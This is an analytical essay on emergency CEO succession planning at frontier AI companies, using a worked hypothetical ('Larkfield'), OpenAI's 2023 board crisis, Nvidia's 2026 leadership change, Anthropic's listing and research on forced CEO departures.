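A judge might order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but would almost certainly leave the choice of chief executive to the board. The board's power to dismiss a chief executive is only as credible as its plan for the next day. OpenAI's directors had almost no such plan when they voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

### What a plan does to the calculation

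With the invented figures used earlier, a dismissal was worthwhile only if it averted more than 120 units of harm. Suppose good preparation by Larkfield's directors raises the dismissal's chance of lasting from 50 to 80 percent and reduces the harm it causes from 60 units to 40.

| What preparation achieves | Chance that dismissal lasts | Cost | Worth using when the harm exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
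| Nothing | 50 percent | 60 | 120 |
| A better chance only | 80 percent | 60 | 75 |
| A lower cost only | 50 percent | 40 | 80 |
| Both | 80 percent | 40 | 50 |

Having a plan matters most when a hold can't solve the problem. If the chief executive has misled the board about three models in a row, the directors might expect 80 units of harm from keeping him. Dismissing him would then lead to a net loss of 20 units without a plan (0.5 × 80 − 60) and a net benefit of 24 units with one (0.8 × 80 − 40).

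In the case of Larkfield's three suspicious test runs, the expected harm was only 40 units, so dismissal would still be a mistake, but the plan helps there too. A hold had a 90 percent chance of lasting because the chief executive believed that the directors could dismiss him. If he stopped believing this and the chance fell to 45 percent, the net benefit of the hold would drop from 27 units to 9 (0.45 × 40 − 9). The plan is therefore worth 18 units in this example even if the board never uses it, which should easily outweigh a few meetings and some legal fees.

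### An emergency plan

An emergency plan sets out who takes over, and what everyone else does, if the chief executive leaves without warning. It should cover illness, death and resignation as well as dismissal, which is sensible anyway and lets directors prepare without appearing to plot. The timetable below is for Larkfield.

| When | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Every year | The independent directors choose an interim leader and a substitute, and both agree in writing |
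| The week before a dismissal | The directors' own lawyer checks the votes and contracts, and the directors finish their written reasons |
| The first ten minutes | The chair tells the chief executive, and the security team closes his access |
| The first hour | The interim leader speaks to staff while directors call suppliers, large investors and government contacts |
| The first day | Key staff receive retention offers, and the board says what will happen to any planned share sale |
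| The first month | The board announces how it will choose a permanent leader |
| Within six months | The board makes the permanent appointment |

The interim leader has to agree in advance. In 2023 the directors asked Mira Murati only on the evening before they announced Altman's removal, according to a Chinese summary of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). She accepted, and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. Within two days she was trying to bring him back. One evening isn't enough time to find out whether colleagues would follow her, or to think about what she would do if they didn't. A yearly agreement gives her that time. It should state that she will serve even if staff object, and that she won't negotiate her predecessor's return without the board's consent.

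The chosen interim leader might still change her mind, so the board needs a substitute. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, said that OpenAI needed "not only a Plan B but a Plan C as well". The interim leader should preferably not be the board's main witness, as Murati was, because the directors will then struggle to explain why they removed the chief executive.

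The board should write two versions of its reasons. Directors and their lawyers need a full record of each allegation, the evidence for it and the chief executive's answer. Staff need a single page with at least two examples they can check. One could be a date on which the chief executive told the board that the safety team had approved a test, when the team's records show that it had refused. At OpenAI's staff meeting, about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out a question about whether a specific event had led to the dismissal. According to 凤凰网, Ilya Sutskever replied that he couldn't give details. If a board can't write the page for staff without exposing a source, it should look for more evidence before it votes.

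The independent directors need a lawyer who doesn't also work for the chief executive. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that sells such advice, points out that experienced advisers see crises like this dozens of times a year, while even a seasoned director may see only a few dozen in a career. Delaware courts look favourably on directors who took competent independent advice. The lawyer should check how much notice a board meeting requires, how many votes the dismissal needs, and the terms on shares in the chief executive's contract. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can dismiss the chief executive but only shareholders can remove him from the board, so the plan may need a committee that can meet without him.

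Everyone outside the boardroom should hear the news at about the same time and from somebody who can answer questions. OpenAI's board published a short statement on the Friday before Thanksgiving week. Foley & Lardner argue that releasing it on a slow news day drew more attention to it, although companies often release bad news on a Friday so that fewer people notice. They also argue that Altman's side gave its account on social media while the board stayed silent. A listed company such as Anthropic has less freedom over timing, because it must disclose a chief executive's departure within four business days and generally can't tell a large shareholder first unless the shareholder agrees to keep the news confidential. Officials whose agencies use the company's models will mostly want to know that the service is secure and who is now responsible for it.

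Control over the model's weights and the computing accounts needs its own checklist. The security team should close the chief executive's access while the chair is telling him of the decision. Before then, the team should have made sure that no single person can copy the weights, delete them or lock everyone else out of the cloud accounts. This rule should apply to everyone, because an angry administrator loyal to the chief executive is a likelier danger than the chief executive himself. The interim leader could also suspend new releases and large training runs for the first 72 hours. This would delay that work by three days but would prevent anyone from rushing a decision through during the confusion.

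Retention offers should go to the people the company can't replace quickly. Larkfield might identify 40 people who run its training cluster, security and safety tests, and promise each of them $3 million for staying 18 months, a total of $120 million. The offers shouldn't require anyone to support the dismissal, because then they would look like bribes.

### Developing successors over several years

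Long-term successor development is meant to find the best leader for the next decade, while an emergency plan needs somebody acceptable who can start within an hour. A finance chief who doesn't want the permanent job may make an excellent caretaker.

EIN Presswire's *Top 5 Corporate Governance Priorities for 2026* advises boards to start discussing succession as soon as a new chief executive starts, let promising executives work with the board, and compare them with outside candidates. A frontier developer could also let each candidate make release decisions for a few months, under supervision. Directors would then see how the candidate behaves when a safety test fails shortly before a launch. They would also get to know executives other than the chief executive, which makes it easier for bad news to reach the board.

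### Nvidia's change of leader

Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for frontier AI, suddenly had to replace its chief executive when Jensen Huang, the co-founder who had led it for 33 years, resigned as president, chief executive and director. The company announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), the independent directors had already hired outside lawyers to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.

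The board appointed the finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim leader the same day and named Harvey Jones as the company's first board chair. Jones said the board expected operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. Nvidia kept its date for announcing results, five days later, and Kress scheduled a company meeting for the day after the announcement. The shares fell more than 14 percent early on 12 November before recovering part of the loss.

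This was close to the timetable a good plan would set, although Nvidia may have improvised it. But Huang resigned, so the board didn't have to defend dismissing him. The case shows that a company can change chief executives quickly even after three decades under one founder, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the founder fought dismissal.

### Shares and pending share sales

Foley & Lardner distinguishes a board's legal power from the actual power of people others will follow. In 2023 OpenAI's employees risked losing a share sale, and Thrive Capital, which led the buyers, also wanted Altman back.

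A board can weaken this pressure by having the company itself buy the shares. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 percent of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Directors who control such a sale can promise that it will go ahead at the agreed price whoever is chief executive. But if Larkfield agrees to buy $1 billion of shares and the dismissal cuts their value by 20 percent, it will pay $200 million more than they are worth.

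After a stock market listing, staff no longer depend on one private sale to sell their shares, but they can also watch the price fall within minutes of a dismissal. Anthropic's staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings as soon as trading began. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), which relays a CNN report, puts about 5,100 employees, or 96 percent of the staff, above $1 million in shares, and about 600 above $100 million. A $3 million retention offer would mean little to someone with over $100 million, so shares that vest only if the person stays would have to be worth far more than $3 million.

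OpenAI is still in the more dangerous position. It was reportedly seeking new money in the autumn at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). For perhaps a year or more, if its board dismissed the chief executive, it would almost always be doing so before a large share sale. The board could refuse any funding agreement that lets investors withdraw because the chief executive has changed, but investors would probably want a lower price in return.

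### Dependence on a cloud provider

In 2023 OpenAI depended on its largest investor, Microsoft, for computing power as well as money. Anthropic has spread this risk. It has committed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to the Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, and up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips rented from two smaller companies. If one supplier became uncooperative, Anthropic could move some of its work to the others, but none could immediately replace a supplier as large as Google.

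Google's parent, Alphabet, also owns nearly 10 percent of Anthropic, and Amazon owns close to 11 percent, counting shares that could still be issued, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Even without votes, a supplier with a stake of about $150 billion in a company has a strong interest in who runs it and can make its views known. But it would damage its own investment if it cut off the company's access to computing power.

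The commitments oblige Anthropic to pay "regardless of actual usage", but a board needs assurance that the supplier will keep providing service. It should look for any clause that lets a supplier reduce service or renegotiate when the chief executive leaves, and try to replace it with a promise of at least twelve months' uninterrupted service. Using several suppliers means smaller discounts and requires engineers to make the same software run on different chips.

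Cash reserves also protect a board from investor pressure. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing, so investors couldn't quickly force it to reinstate a chief executive by withholding the next funding round. But its commitments are much larger than its reserves, and a long dispute would eventually make borrowing harder.

### Rival job offers and personal loyalty

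California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a board there can't order its staff to stay. It could ask a partner such as Microsoft to promise, as part of a supply agreement, not to recruit the developer's staff in large numbers for a year after a change of leadership. Lawyers would have to draft this promise carefully. American antitrust law forbids employers to agree not to hire each other's workers unless the agreement is a reasonable part of a genuine collaboration, and California courts are hostile even to some agreements that meet this test. Such a promise also weakens employees' bargaining power.

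A safer measure is to limit what the partner may do with the developer's technology. If a licence doesn't include the weights of the newest models, people who leave for the partner have to start again. The partner will pay less for a narrower licence.

Loyalty to the chief executive is harder to deal with because he may have earned it. Directors can make sure other executives also know the main investors, speak to staff and deal with governments, and can meet employees themselves several times a year. These steps take time and slightly reduce the chief executive's authority, which he may reasonably resent. They also won't help much if the board dismisses him without a fair hearing.

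At Anthropic, the loyalty is among the seven founders, who left OpenAI as a group in 2020, according to The Straits Times. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, the other six could keep the company running better than almost any outsider, or they could leave with him. The directors should find out which is more likely by discussing an emergency plan with each founder at a time when no dismissal is being considered.

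### How many boards are prepared

Many ordinary companies don't have a usable plan for replacing their chief executive. In a 2010 survey of 140 directors and chief executives by Stanford University and the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, more than half could not immediately name someone to take over. In 2025, almost half the directors of consumer companies said that their company had no succession plan or that they weren't sure whether it had one, according to EIN Presswire's *Consumers Cutback, CEOs Depart, and Boards Act* (2026). Across all industries, about half of directors weren't confident that their company would choose an insider if it had to replace its chief executive tomorrow.

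Deloitte (2026) surveyed 300 executives of American family businesses and found that 57 percent had a succession plan and 23 percent were carrying one out. Among those who had fallen behind, 62 percent said succession wasn't a critical priority at the moment. Such surveys mostly ask about succession plans in general. Recruiters and consultants who sell help with succession often publish these surveys. A company can also have a plan that names nobody who has agreed to serve. The share of boards ready for an emergency is therefore probably lower than the figures suggest.

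### How often boards force out a chief executive

Forced departures are hard to count because companies rarely announce them as forced. EIN Presswire's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026) counts 22 chief executives who left S&P 500 companies in the first quarter of 2026, but does not separate out those whose boards pushed them out. Nvidia's announcement describes a resignation, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports, citing one unnamed person, that the board had met to discuss removing Huang. A researcher could reasonably classify his departure as voluntary or forced.

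The consultancy Strategy& counted 89 chief executives forced out of the world's 2,500 largest listed companies in 2018, or 3.6 percent. It attributed 39 percent of these departures to ethical lapses, such as fraud, bribery or sexual misconduct. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen did not classify departures as forced or voluntary. They estimated how many chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well, and concluded that poor performance caused between 38 and 55 percent of all departures. Boards therefore seem to force out chief executives more often than announcements suggest, mostly for poor financial performance. Neither study measures how often boards do so over safety.

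### How companies perform afterwards

Strategy& estimated in an earlier study that large companies that dismissed their chief executives lost an average of $1.8 billion in shareholder value compared with companies that planned the change. The dismissals may have caused little of this loss, because boards usually dismiss chief executives when the company is already in trouble. This selection problem affects evidence throughout the subject.

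The bias can also work the other way. David and Diane Denis (1995) found that profits at American companies fell sharply before forced departures and rose substantially afterwards, but a company at its lowest point often recovers whatever its board does. Mark Huson, Paul Malatesta and Robert Parrino (2004) tried to allow for this by comparing companies that changed leaders with others that had done about as badly. They still found an improvement, and it was larger where outsiders dominated the board.

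Michael Ewens and Matt Marx dealt with selection more directly in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), a study of young American companies with venture capital. In the raw data, companies that replaced a founder did worse. The researchers then estimated the effect of replacement using changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any particular company. This estimate suggested that replacing a founder improved performance. The finding applies mainly to companies that replaced a founder because a good outsider was available. The study also measured commercial success, so investors' replacement of a founder for being too cautious could count as an improvement.

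Illness provides the cleanest evidence on sudden absences because boards don't choose when it happens. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) compared Danish companies before and after their chief executives went into hospital. Profits fell, especially at growing companies and in industries that depend on highly skilled people, and the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. Frontier developers are growing and depend on highly skilled people, but they are far larger than most of the Danish companies and have more managers to share the work.

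In a 2010 study, Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel found that companies that appointed an interim chief executive performed worse and were more likely to fail later, particularly when the interim leader wasn't the board's chair. This is probably partly because companies turn to interim leaders after something unexpected has happened. The result is still a reason to keep the search for a permanent successor short and to consider an independent chair for the interim role.

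The studies do not support the idea that dismissing a chief executive usually ruins a company. They offer little direct evidence that written emergency plans work, so the increase from 50 to 80 percent in the calculation remains a guess.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Neither company appears to have published an emergency plan or named an emergency successor. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt guidelines that cover succession, including in an emergency. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, has no such rule.

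At many companies the nominating and governance committee prepares for succession. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to control nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board. A Reuters report published by KSL says that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on this committee. As president, she is an obvious candidate to succeed her brother as chief executive. Her knowledge would be useful in discussing long-term candidates, but Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, and the other directors whom the trust elected should be responsible for the emergency plan, because it has to cover her brother's dismissal.

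Anthropic has disclosed more about what will happen after its founders leave. Once most of them have gone and their Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, and shareholders will elect one group a year. On a board of seven, with groups of two, two and three, nobody could win a majority of four seats at a single annual meeting. Employees' Class E shares will expire at the same time as the founders' share, so thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

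Staggered terms would protect directors who had just dismissed a popular chief executive, as well as directors who refused to dismiss a dangerous one, because shareholders couldn't replace most of them for over a year. Unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors of a staggered board in mid-term only for cause, such as misconduct. If Anthropic's charter applied this rule to the trust's seats, the trustees would lose their quickest remedy against directors who simply disagreed with them.

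In April 2026 some OpenAI shareholders privately questioned whether Altman should lead the company through a stock market listing and suggested Bret Taylor, the board's chair, as his successor, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The company's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman, and Taylor called him "uniquely qualified". Altman had said on a podcast that he was "zero percent" excited about running a public company. He had already handed over many of his management duties, which should make the company easier to run without him.

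Taylor has run a large software company and knows OpenAI well, so he would be a plausible interim leader. But he would have a vote on Altman's dismissal, and a director who stands to get the job isn't a neutral judge. OpenAI could decide now that any director on the emergency list must withdraw from that vote. It would also have to specify whether a director who withdraws is still counted when calculating the reported two-thirds threshold. If so, withdrawing would have the same effect as voting to keep Altman.

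### Rivalry between candidates

The most common objection to naming a successor is that it starts a contest. General Electric openly considered three executives to replace Jack Welch. After it chose Jeffrey Immelt in November 2000, the other two soon left to run Home Depot and 3M. A frontier developer that lost its head of research this way might regret naming a successor.

The objection applies mainly to long-term development. An emergency list can stay confidential among the independent directors and the people on it, and the first person on it can be someone who has promised not to seek the permanent job. The chief executive needs to know that the list exists, or it won't influence him, but he doesn't need to know who is on it. He may find out through gossip anyway and try to get rid of that person. The directors could require their own approval before the company dismisses anyone on the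 list.

A named successor also has a motive to bring the board bad news about the chief executive. Directors should check such warnings against records that the successor doesn't control, but they shouldn't ignore them, because senior executives are often the only people who see the problem.

### Could investors misuse easier removal?

A plan that makes it safer to dismiss a reckless chief executive also makes it safer to dismiss a cautious one. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive delays a model for six months over a safety test and the investors want someone faster. Having an interim leader, a communications plan and retention money already in place would make it easier for them to push for a replacement.

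*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the commercial company's directors in any twelve months. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft owned 27 percent of the company and the other holders outside the Foundation owned 47 percent. If all those shares had equal votes, the other holders had only 63.5 percent of the votes outside the Foundation (47 ÷ 74), so they couldn't remove a director without Microsoft. The Foundation can also immediately replace any director the investors remove with a person of its choice. Fried and Reiter conclude that the right to remove directors gives investors little power.

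Fried and Reiter worry more about directors whom investors can't remove. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose largely self-appointed board could overrule the owner, Unilever, on the company's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would end sales in Israel through its local licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling there permanently. They think OpenAI's directors similarly endangered investors in 2023 and may have left the company less safe, because Altman stayed and prominent safety-minded researchers later left. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

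They may be right, but directors who answer to investors would also have less reason to stop a profitable but unsafe release. Ben & Jerry's also illustrates this danger. In December 2025 its new owner, Magnum, introduced a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

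A developer can keep its succession plan and still reduce the risk of misuse. The independent directors should control the plan, and the rules could require them to give the safety committee or the trust written reasons before using it. An interim leader could also have to keep the existing safety rules and any current hold for the first 90 days unless that body agrees to a change. Investors who wanted to remove a cautious chief executive would then have to wait three months before his successor could release the model he had delayed. This requirement might occasionally keep a bad safety procedure in place a few weeks too long, but it would barely hinder a board that dismissed a chief executive for recklessness.
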